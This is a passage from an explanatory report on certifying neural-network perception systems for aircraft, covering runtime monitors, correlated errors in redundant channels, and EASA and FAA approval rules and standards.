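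The simplest detectors check explicit parameters. Software compares the aircraft's position, attitude and height, measured by other sensors, with the ranges in the ODD. Engineers can verify these checks by conventional means, but the checks do not use the image.

Software can measure an image's brightness, its contrast (how widely the pixel values vary) and its entropy (roughly, how much texture it has), and reject images whose values fall outside the expected range. Cima and colleagues warn that adjusting images to a standard brightness does not solve the problem of dark ones. The adjusted image passes the check, but it may contain less detail than one taken in good light.

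More elaborate detectors learn what to measure. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and then rebuilds the image from it. If the rebuilt image is a poor match for the original, the original was probably unlike the training images. Other detectors examine the values inside the network they monitor.

All these methods replace the image with a shorter summary. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, and the summary may have only four. If a set of images comes from the right distribution, its summaries have the right distribution too, so an improbable set of summaries is evidence that something is wrong with the images. A probable set of summaries does not show that the images are right, because many different images share one summary. Turning a photograph of a runway upside down leaves its brightness,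 contrast and entropy unchanged, and placing a traffic cone on the apron barely changes them.

A more detailed summary lets fewer strange images through. Engineers can measure how much an autoencoder's embedding preserves by checking how well it rebuilds test images, but this only covers images they already have. Cima and colleagues add that it can be hard to work out which embeddings normal flights would produce, and how often. This is easy with explicit parameters, but people have to choose them and may overlook the important ones.

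### How well detectors have worked

Dario and colleagues tested one detector of each broad type on the 2,212 runway images. The first checked position and attitude against the ODD. The second checked brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in the image. The third checked values from the network's last layer. The team had grouped the values from correct detections on the training images and drawn a box around each group, and this third detector rejected any detection whose values fell outside all the boxes.

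The runway detector itself was wrong on 20 per cent of the images, partly because the team required its box to match the true one closely. The rates below are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image measures | 20% | 19% |
| Values in the network's last layer | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

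Together, the three monitors caught half the errors, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all images, as the last column shows. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. Only the third monitor was clearly selective, and it missed four in five errors.

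Dario and colleagues also damaged the images on purpose. The next table shows how the monitor based on image measures responded.

| Damage | Network's error rate | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light random noise | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
| Light change in brightness | 28% | 85% | 80% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium blur, as through frosted glass | 39% | 16% | 22% |

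This monitor detects unusual images well, but it cannot predict which ones the network will get wrong. It rejected almost every noisy image, although the network would have been right on two thirds of them. It accepted most images with frosted blur, although that blur nearly doubled the network's error rate. Dario and colleagues argue that rejecting most damaged images is acceptable because they are rare. That seems right for a faulty camera, but less so for fog, when a pilot may most want help finding the runway.

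These were deliberately simple monitors on a small detector, and better monitors exist. A network that is wrong on a fifth of its images is far from ready for use in an aircraft, and a more accurate one might make errors that are easier or harder to spot. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system whose designers included an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images. The designers did not treat it as a trusted component, so they did not use it to enforce safety.

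The earlier, invented budget for the traffic detector assumed that its monitor would miss one in ten encounters outside the ODD. These experiments don't support a miss rate that low for subtle changes. If the monitor missed half of those encounters, the budget's largest term would rise from 0.001 to 0.005, and the total would triple to about 0.006 per encounter.

### Predictions made before the flights

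Supporters and sceptics could test their disagreement directly. The runway studies report scores on data that the researchers already had. A developer could instead commit to a prediction about flights that have not happened yet:

1. Freeze the network and its monitor, and give a copy to the authority.
2. Have someone independent draw new airports by lot from those where customers intend to fly.
3. Deposit a predicted upper limit on the error rate at each airport, and on the share of images that the monitor will reject.
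4. Fly there for a year, recording the system's output without showing it to the pilots.
5. Have a separate team determine the right answers and compare the results with the prediction.

The prediction has to include the monitor's rejections. Otherwise, a developer could keep the error rate low by having the monitor reject every difficult image.

The number of airports matters more than the number of images, since images of one runway tend to look alike. If the prediction held at all of 59 airports drawn at random from the list, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that it holds at more than 95 per cent of the airports on the list. If it failed at several airports and the monitor gave no warning, the sceptics would have strong evidence that the test data had not represented the flights. The failures would also show what the description had left out.

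A successful trial would support bounds at the looser limits but not at the strictest ones. Showing that the prediction fails at fewer than one airport in 1,000 would require testing it at about 3,000 airports, ten times as many as were on the list of busy airports from which LARD 2.0 began. Conditions also keep changing after approval, so the developer would have to keep making and checking predictions for as long as the system is in service.

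## Are a network's errors independent of one another?

Even a correct prediction of a network's error rate does not show whether the errors are scattered or come in runs. This is the second point on which the four views disagree. Filters and redundant channels can turn a modest error rate per image into a very low failure rate per hour only if errors seldom occur together, whether in successive images or in two channels that check each other. Supporters of statistical bounds and of redundant designs think careful engineering can achieve this, but sceptics doubt that anyone can demonstrate it.

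Suppose a traffic detector misses an approaching aircraft in 10 per cent of images and gets ten images in which to find it. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. Now suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is of a kind that the network never detects, such as a white glider over snow. With *q* for the share of such encounters, *p* for the miss rate in the others and *n* for the number of images, the chance of missing the aircraft every time is

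*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ ≈ 10⁻⁴

Using a hundred images would not lower this figure, because only the second term shrinks as images are added. An image-level test would barely reveal the problem, because the undetectable encounters raise the miss rate per image only from 10 to 10.009 per cent.

If a relevant encounter occurs once every ten flight hours, the two answers give failure rates of 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁵ per hour. Cima and colleagues class an unannounced failure to report a threatening aircraft as hazardous if the system advises a pilot, and as catastrophic if the aircraft flies itself. The lower rate would meet every limit, but the higher rate only just meets the hazardous limit for a light single-engine aeroplane and is 10,000 times the catastrophic limit for a large aeroplane.

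### Runs of errors in successive images

A Kalman filter moves its predicted position part of the way towards each new detection. The fraction of the distance that it moves is

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction and *R* that of the detection. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the detection one of 20 metres, *K* is 100/500, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way. The filter then lowers its own standard deviation to 8.9 metres, because it has gained a measurement. This is right if each detection has a fresh random error. If every detection is 30 metres too far left, the estimate drifts to the wrong place while its stated uncertainty falls.

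Cima and colleagues therefore treat the network as a sensor and list what a Kalman filter needs from it: errors that average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated over time. The errors need not be normally distributed, since the filter is still the best linear method when they aren't.

Whether a network's errors meet these conditions depends on their cause. Some errors are isolated, and changing a single pixel might correct them, so the network will probably get the next image right. Others occur where the training data were sparse or the task is harder, and these are likely to persist from one image to the next. Cima and colleagues want developers to look for persistent errors by checking averages over subsets of the operating conditions, because a good overall average can hide poor performance in some of them. They also have the network process each image separately and leave the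 time dimension to conventional software. This makes the system easier to analyse, but errors can still occur in runs because successive images show almost the same scene.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured these runs in Daedalean's landing system by calculating how far apart in time two images must be before their errors count as uncorrelated. Averaged over the real approaches in the training data, the gap was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for five measurements of the runway's geometry. On one validation approach, at Buochs in Switzerland, it ranged from 0.6 to 6 seconds.

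At six images a second, three seconds is 18 images, so a 90-second approach yields 540 images but only about as much evidence as 30 independent ones. Correlation also makes smoothing less effective. Averaging over two seconds would reduce independent errors by 71 per cent, but it would reduce errors whose correlation fades exponentially over this timescale by only about 18 per cent.

In its simulations of the Kalman filter, the team nevertheless drew a new random error for every image. The filter removed most of the noise, and no large outliers appeared in 20 runs of each of two approaches. Those results are encouraging only if the errors are independent, which the team's own measurements contradict. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that a complete analysis would have to include the correlation or use a filter designed for correlated errors.

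They also assumed that misses are independent for the tracker, which drops a runway after a set number of successive misses. With a 10 per cent miss rate, they calculated a 1.6 per cent chance of losing the runway during a five-minute track if the limit is five misses, and a chance of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it is ten. But ten images last only 1.7 seconds, so whatever hid the runway in one image may still be there in the next. If the chance of a miss rose to 90 per cent after each miss, the network could still miss the runway in 10 per cent of images overall, but the tracker would lose it about seven times in five minutes, even with the limit of ten.

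False detections raise the same issue. A tracker easily discards spurious runways that appear at random places in the image, but the false runways on the Florida test flights were real objects, which stay in place as a runway would. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute them mainly to a lack of data and to a setting that favoured false detections over misses.

### Common causes in redundant channels

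Designers of redundant hardware have long dealt with failures that coincide. Two pumps may wear out independently, but one flood can stop both. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the channels at once. If each channel fails with probability *p*, two channels fail together with probability

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 10⁻³ and β = 5 per cent, shared causes contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability that both channels fail, and coincidence adds only about 10⁻⁶. The total is about 50 times the 10⁻⁶ that independence would give. A third channel would nearly eliminate coincidental failures but would not reduce those from shared causes, so redundancy can improve on a single channel by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 here.

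*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives almost the same formula for two neural networks, ρ*p* + *p*². Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. Even with a correlation of 0.01, adding the second network reduces the error rate by at most a factor of about 100.

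*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes a design for driverless freight trains with three camera modules, each with one channel of conventional image processing and one neural network. The train brakes if any channel reports an obstacle. The paper assumes that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the channels' errors are independent, a module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles and all three modules miss 0.0016³. With two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day, that makes 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, below the paper's limit of 10⁻⁷. If one obstacle in 10,000 escaped all six channels, the rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁶, more than 80 times the limit.

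Gleirscher and colleagues name bad weather as a common cause of errors that designers cannot remove, and expect at least one channel to notice it and stop the train. For other causes, they propose identifying the pixels that each channel relied on and testing whether the two sets are statistically independent. They give no results, and it is doubtful that this test shows whether the channels' errors are independent, because two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, and two that rely on different pixels can still both fail in the dark. Gleirscher and colleagues also note that the railway standard accepts this kind of redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults.

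### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to make errors independent by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. The computers would run all the versions and take a majority vote. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form of this for its slats and flaps, running two programs on different microprocessors. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the flight to continue. This design protects against an error in one program but not against the same error in both.

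*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the idea directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, which earlier use had cleared of many ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

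The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But on some tests, eight versions failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of seeing even one such test in the whole experiment would have been less than one in ten billion, even if every version that failed had the highest failure rate the published ranges allow. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the experiment's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

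This seems to happen because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had given them most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a partial replication with a different problem also found that failures were not independent, but its author later argued that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one. The dispute is therefore about how much credit a second version should get.

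### Networks that make the same mistakes

Neural networks often share training data and are always tested on the same hard images. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, varying what the networks in each pair had in common. The table gives the correlation between each pair's errors. The shares of images that both networks got wrong are calculated from the published correlations and accuracies.

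| What differed between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Both wrong, letters | Correlation, photographs | Both wrong, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random starting weights | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Network design | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.74 | 23% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.66 | 26% |
| Design, training images and method of setting the starting weights | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.65 | 26% |

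If the errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on only about 1 per cent of the letters. Changing the design made no real difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation but also made each network less accurate, so they failed together at least as often as before. This matters for designs like the runway sign classifier, whose safety case depends on two differently built networks not making the same mistakes.

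The networks' confidence was a poor indicator of shared errors. Among the images on which both networks were most confident, the correlation between their errors was close to 1, so when one was wrong the other almost always was too. Some of those images may have been mislabelled. If the labels were right, these errors are the worst kind for a filter that gives more weight to confident outputs.

These were toy problems with high error rates, and networks accurate enough for an aircraft might behave differently. Evidence from other kinds of model gives little reason to expect their errors to be more independent. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), models with similar algorithms made similar errors on tables of data, images and text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came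 from the same developer or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this trend.

More recently, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three language models from different companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Language models learn from heavily overlapping text, so this figure does not apply to runway detectors. The tendency of errors to become more correlated as accuracy improves is more relevant, because β may rise as developers improve each channel. Better networks would still fail together less often, unless the correlation grew faster than the error rate fell.

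### What designers can do about it

Designers can train two networks to avoid making the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty for shared errors. A mild penalty raised a pair's combined accuracy on letters from 93.5 to almost 94.5 per cent. A severe penalty brought the correlation between the networks' errors below 0.3, but their average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent.

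Errors were less correlated when the networks had different views. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. All five were still wrong at once on about 3 per cent of the digits, roughly thirty times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that correlations this low would reduce the amount of testing needed by at most a factor of ten.

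For an aircraft, the natural next step is to add a different kind of sensor. Cima and colleagues mention an existing standard for combining radar tracks with the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar, so adding radar should remove many shared causes of failure. Some remain, because a small glider can be hard to see, reflect radar poorly and broadcast nothing. There appear to be no published measurements of how often a camera and a radar miss the same aircraft, so the size of this benefit is still a matter of judgement.

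Testing whole encounters with the filter running gives a failure rate that already includes any runs of errors, though it doesn't make the system safer. It also gives a much smaller sample. About 30,000 encounters without a failure would support a rate of 10⁻⁴ per encounter, but only if the encounters are independent. Repeated passes by one test aircraft on one afternoon would not be independent.

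The same trials can measure the benefit of redundancy. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one encounter in 100. If 3,000 varied encounters include none that both miss, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the pair misses fewer than one in 1,000, which is at least a tenfold benefit from the second sensor. If their errors were independent, the benefit would be hundredfold, but demonstrating that would take about 30,000 encounters, as many as testing the pair as a single system. Gottschalk and colleagues find more generally that proving a correlation is low enough to justify multiplying two error rates takes about as much data as the multiplication was supposed to save.

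## What regulators and standards bodies accept

Even if a developer can show that a traffic detector misses at most one relevant aircraft in 1,000, an authority still has to decide whether that is good enough for a helicopter, a four-seat aeroplane or an airliner. The four views lead to different answers here too. A supporter of statistical bounds would allow machine learning in any function whose limit the figure meets. A supporter of proof would prefer functions that engineers can specify completely. Someone who wants to limit the learned component would ask what happens to the aircraft after a miss. A sceptic would refuse any function near the strictest limits, whatever the test results.

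EASA and the FAA have kept their safety limits for learned components and narrowed the range of functions they will consider. EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Both regulators want to begin with frozen models in less critical functions, and EASA will not at first accept a learned component at level A or B.

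### Sharing the work with a pilot

EASA sorts AI systems into levels according to how they divide the work with people.

| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting flight data in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Landing guidance that a pilot consults |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | A sign reader that brakes the aircraft |
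| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement at the time | An aircraft that lands with no pilot |

EASA splits each of the top three levels into A and B. AIN's *EASA Addresses AI Implementation Updated Concept Paper* (2024) gives Daedalean's visual landing system as an example of level 1A and a tool that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot as an example of 1B.

Every learned component has both an AI level and a development assurance level (DAL). The DAL covers the risk of harm, which the AI level does not measure. For example, landing guidance at AI level 1 only advises, but a pilot who follows wrong advice in poor visibility can still hit the ground.

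### EASA's route from guidance to rules

EASA published its plan, AI Roadmap 2.0, in May 2023. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, which gives objectives and examples for levels 1 and 2. EASA calls the objectives usable but not definitive, and warns that the information does not guarantee approval. It can still apply them to a real project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which EASA and an applicant settle a question that the existing rules leave open.

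The Concept Paper lists "particular sources of uncertainties" among the main challenges of machine learning. It also mentions that aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules and the software applies them.

EASA proposed its first AI rules on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It presents them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which EASA has to carry over into aviation rules because the Act also amended the basic European aviation law. The proposal covers AI that learns from data. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes its aim of preparing for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which correspond to levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the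 first step of a longer rulemaking task.

That task is unfinished. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual parts of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates this consolidation phase from 2024 to 2027, so applicants will probably depend on case-by-case agreements for some time.

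The guidance is moving ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also explores level 3, including operations in which the human user is elsewhere or absent. It is a draft, so it does not mean that EASA is ready to approve an aircraft that flies itself.

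### What an applicant has to show

In 2025, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company compared the European and American approaches. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the main technical objectives in EASA's Concept Paper:

- Performance (LM-02 and LM-05): choose suitable measures, and test the model against them on independent data that reflect real operation.
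- Generalisation (LM-04): provide "quantifiable generalization bounds".
- Training tools (LM-03): qualify the training software if the applicant wants credit for it in the safety argument.
- Installation (LM-06): document every change made to the model for the flight computer, and show that none of them degrades its behaviour.
- Data (DM-07 and DM-08): write requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labelling, then check that the data meet them.

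LM-04 makes the statistical case part of certification. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that applicants typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, but they mention no figure that the bound must meet. That figure presumably has to come from each system's safety assessment. Since bounds calculated from training data are usually useless for deep networks, it would be sensible to read LM-04 as allowing a test-based bound, with applicants putting most of their effort into showing that the test data represent the operational design domain (ODD).

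The bound covers only conditions inside that domain. EASA therefore asks for evidence that the system performs safely within its declared domain, and suggests that authorities ask how operators will detect data drift or unexpected behaviour after installation. The Concept Paper sets separate objectives for mitigating the remaining safety risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA expects further measures to deal with this risk when engineers cannot fully understand a model's internal logic. Runtime assurance, with its conventional monitors and fallbacks, is an obvious way to provide those measures.

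Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European pilots' association ECA, which wants a stricter rule and considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. Read strictly, that would exclude most neural networks that process camera images. Durand and colleagues would allow a black box with good enough test results. EASA takes a position between the two. It asks for explanations that suit the user and the situation, and accepts other safeguards where those explanations are insufficient.

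### No learned components at levels A and B

EASA will initially accept only applications in which the learned component contains no level A or B items and was trained offline on labelled examples (supervised learning). Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this restriction to a lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance techniques, and EASA intends to revisit it.

Most of the systems in the earlier examples have both an AI level and a DAL. The AI levels in this table follow from EASA's definitions, and the DALs come from the studies of each system.

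| Function | AI level | DAL | Within EASA's initial limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading airport signs aloud to the pilot | 1 | D | Yes |
| Warning of a "do not enter" sign and braking | 2 | C | Yes |
| Taxiing by signs with no pilot | 3 | B or A | No |
| Landing guidance that a pilot consults in clear daylight | 1 | C | Yes |
| Landing with no pilot | 3 | A | No |

EASA's limit applies to the assurance level, and the same level can correspond to more severe harm on a small aircraft than on a large one. Level C covers major failure conditions on an airliner, but on a light single-engine aeroplane it also covers hazardous and catastrophic ones. Read literally, the limit would allow a network whose failure could kill everyone in a four-seat aeroplane but exclude one whose failure would dangerously overload an airliner's crew.

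For example, if the traffic detector advises a pilot, an unannounced miss is hazardous. EASA could therefore consider the detector for a light single-engine aeroplane, where it would need level C, but not for an airliner, where it would need level B.

For major failure conditions on an airliner, EASA's limit roughly matches the sceptics' calculations, since a large trial fleet could demonstrate the required failure rate in about a year. For a catastrophic failure condition on a light single-engine aeroplane, an applicant could meet EASA's restriction on levels and still be unable to demonstrate the required rate by testing.

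EASA also does not reduce the assurance level simply because a learned component is one part of a larger system. This could be a problem for runtime assurance and for the runway sign classifier, which both rely on developing the learned component less rigorously than the whole system. The word "simply" may allow such designs if the applicant can show that a monitor or a second network contains the learned component's errors. An applicant would be wise to settle this with EASA before building an aircraft around such a design.

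### A standard that stops at level C

Regulations set the requirements an applicant must meet, and industry standards usually describe how to meet them. For machine learning, a joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and the American body SAE International has been working on a standard since 2019. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If the European and American aviation authorities both recognise it, it could play the same role for machine-learning components that DO-178C plays for software.

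SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as it stood in August 2025. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. It applies only to frozen models trained by supervised learning, and developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for anything above level C.

The standard introduces the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat it as a single unit for assurance. A runway detector's constituent, for example, might include the network and the software that crops and rescales its images. The work follows a W-shaped process like EASA's, from requirements through data and training to verification. Engineers then implement the finished model under the existing standards, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware. Finally, they check that the installed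 version still performs like the trained model within its software or system. This step is necessary because a programmer can implement each piece of a network faithfully and still end up with a system that behaves differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can check for this only after integration.

The committee's slides treat an installed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some errors. These statements are consistent if "correct" means that the model meets a requirement such as "miss no more than one aircraft in 1,000". A single missed aircraft would then not make the model incorrect, as long as the error rate stayed within the limit. Up to level C, the draft therefore relies on a bounded error rate for much of the assurance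 that traced correctness would otherwise provide, with records of the development process as supporting evidence.

The first issue leaves out information security and human factors, which separate groups are studying. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and any model that keeps learning in service. Leaving out human factors matters for level 1 systems because much of their safety depends on what the pilot does with the output.

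The standard is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments from August to mid-September, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. It appears to have remained unpublished in early December. A companion report of use cases, planned for mid-2026, now has a target date of June 2027.

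### The FAA starts from projects

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, a model frozen in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change. Developers of learned AI can complete the safety work before installation, as they do with other software. Nobody can check every version of a learning AI in advance, so the safety argument would have to cover the learning itself. The FAA regards this as a research topic that may need new regulations.

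The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models, because they require a system to do its job without creating an unacceptable hazard and do not specify how engineers must build it. It does not expect its guidance on software and complex hardware to be adequate, partly because of the traceability problem. Failure analysis is also difficult, because engineers may be unable to identify the ways a network can fail. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the component and more tests on the complete system and aircraft.

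The FAA doubts that one guideline could define the right evidence for every application. It prefers to agree on the evidence project by project, in documents called issue papers, and to gain experience in lower-risk applications such as small drones. It says level D may be appropriate for these drones, even for systems that could cause a loss of control, because nobody is aboard.

Collins Aerospace took this route with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose it because it is level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance in an approved issue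 paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues see this as proof that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, since an agreed means of compliance is not an approved product. The function is also an easy case, because its inputs are presumably a few numbers and the original algorithm can supply the right answer for any of them. An applicant with a neural network that processes camera images has no such reference to test against.

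*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* recommends AI-specific standards, but it is a research report and does not commit the FAA to them.

### Where the two authorities differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. Both authorities accept that current standards are inadequate for machine learning, and both are helping to write ED-324. Neither treats a neural network more leniently than conventional software at the same level. The table lists the main differences.

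| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Write general objectives, then approve products | Learn from individual products, then write general guidance |
| Tool for early projects | Certification Review Items and special conditions | Issue papers |
| Critical functions | No learned components at level A or B at first | Begin with low-risk functions and move up with experience |
| Human factors | Objectives specific to AI | Existing guidance on automation, unless AI adds a new risk |
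| Ethics | Part of the framework | Outside the roadmap |
| Concern about ED-324 | It may come too late for EASA's rulemaking | It concentrates on the process instead of the finished model |

EASA calls its framework "AI trustworthiness", whereas the FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI because it wants people to treat a network as an algorithm whose designer is responsible for it.

The last row of the table could cause the most trouble for applicants. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model that an applicant should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the installed system:

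- precision: how closely the output matches the expected output in the data;
- behaviour: what the model does inside its ODD, which is intended, and outside it, which is unintended;
- expected error: a statistical measure of how wrong its predictions will be;
- level of confidence: a quantitative assessment of how good the calculated output is;
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes;
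- data completeness: whether the data cover all valid values of the input.

This list is close to what a supporter of statistical bounds would ask for, and proofs could help with sensitivity. Its definition of unintended behaviour is odd, though. If the traffic cone that the network labelled as a helicopter was in ordinary daylight within the ODD, the label would count as intended behaviour with a large error. Data completeness is much easier to check for a cruise-altitude function than for a camera, since nobody can cover all the valid values of an image.

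The FAA has a good argument for examining the finished model. Even perfect process records don't guarantee an accurate network, and testers can measure a frozen network's accuracy directly. But that measurement is reliable only if the developers kept the test data out of training, and showing this requires development records. An applicant who wants approval in both markets will probably need both kinds of evidence.

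Bezzecchi and colleagues worry that doing the work twice could make learned components too expensive to certify. They recommend finishing ED-324, running joint certification projects, and using the existing agreement under which the United States and the European Union recognise each other's findings. Bezzecchi and both colleagues work for companies that would benefit, but their concern is reasonable because a small manufacturer could struggle to pay for two safety arguments about the same network.

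### Has anyone got a learned component approved?

The traffic detectors built on Daedalean's technology are the most advanced applications for a camera network. They include PilotEye and the helicopter system Ailumina Vista, both intended for level C. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned components by the end of the year. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, later said that a traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

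No approval seems to have been announced by early December 2026. In its September paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA still described AI assistance to aircrew as something people were exploring. It listed guidance, a rule proposal and research as recent achievements, but no approved product. The defence company Destinus bought Daedalean in January 2026, and it is unclear how much effort the new owner will put into civil certification.

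More than four years have passed since Daedalean applied, and other companies still have no approved example to copy. The applicant and EASA are working out for the first time what evidence is needed, and applications for conventional avionics run late too, so the delay does not show that the detector is unsafe or that EASA has rejected it.

Collision avoidance is a partial exception. According to the FAA's roadmap, the standards for the newest airborne system, ACAS X, replaced hand-designed scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. But ACAS X does not interpret images, so its standards do not show whether an authority will approve a learned component for perception.

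### What happens after approval

Assessment would continue after approval. EASA wants learned systems to record data for monitoring whether people use them safely, letting the manufacturer continuously reassess their safety, and investigating accidents. The FAA would monitor a frozen model through each aircraft type's existing continued operational safety programme. Soudain expects the traffic detector to undergo continuous safety assessment once it enters service.

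Service data could eventually test predictions that nobody can check before approval. Suppose 500 aircraft carry the traffic detector and each flies 400 hours a year, giving 200,000 flight hours. If no detector fails dangerously in that year, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour with 95 per cent confidence, which is close to the limit for a hazardous condition on a light single-engine aeroplane.

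That calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a share *r* of the failures, then *T* hours with none noticed support only

λ ≤ 3 / (*rT*)

If pilots notice and report one miss in ten, the bound for the first year rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Software could bring *r* close to 1 for aircraft that broadcast their positions by comparing those positions with the detector's output. Service data are weakest for aircraft that broadcast nothing, such as some gliders, which are also the aircraft that pilots most need help to see. The detector and the pilot might both miss such a glider, leaving no report. Reviewers could search the recorded images for these gliders. If they had time for a random 2,000 of the 200,000 hours and found no misses, the bound would be 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, assuming they saw every glider in the recordings.

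Landing guidance is much easier to check. After each landing, the manufacturer can compare the network's output with the runway's known position and the aircraft's recorded path. If the same fleet made 150,000 independent approaches in a year without seriously wrong guidance, the data would support a serious error rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. The manufacturer could also see which airports and weather conditions the test data had missed.

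Service data can also reveal change. Suppose the manufacturer predicted from testing that the detector would miss 1 per cent of aircraft that broadcast their position, and the fleet meets 10,000 of them in a year. The manufacturer should expect about 100 misses, give or take 10 if they are independent. A year with 150 misses would clearly suggest that something had changed, perhaps the traffic, the cameras or the places where customers fly. The FAA expects developers to consider from the start the conditions a system will meet throughout its life. It would handle later changes through the same safety programme it uses for other equipment.

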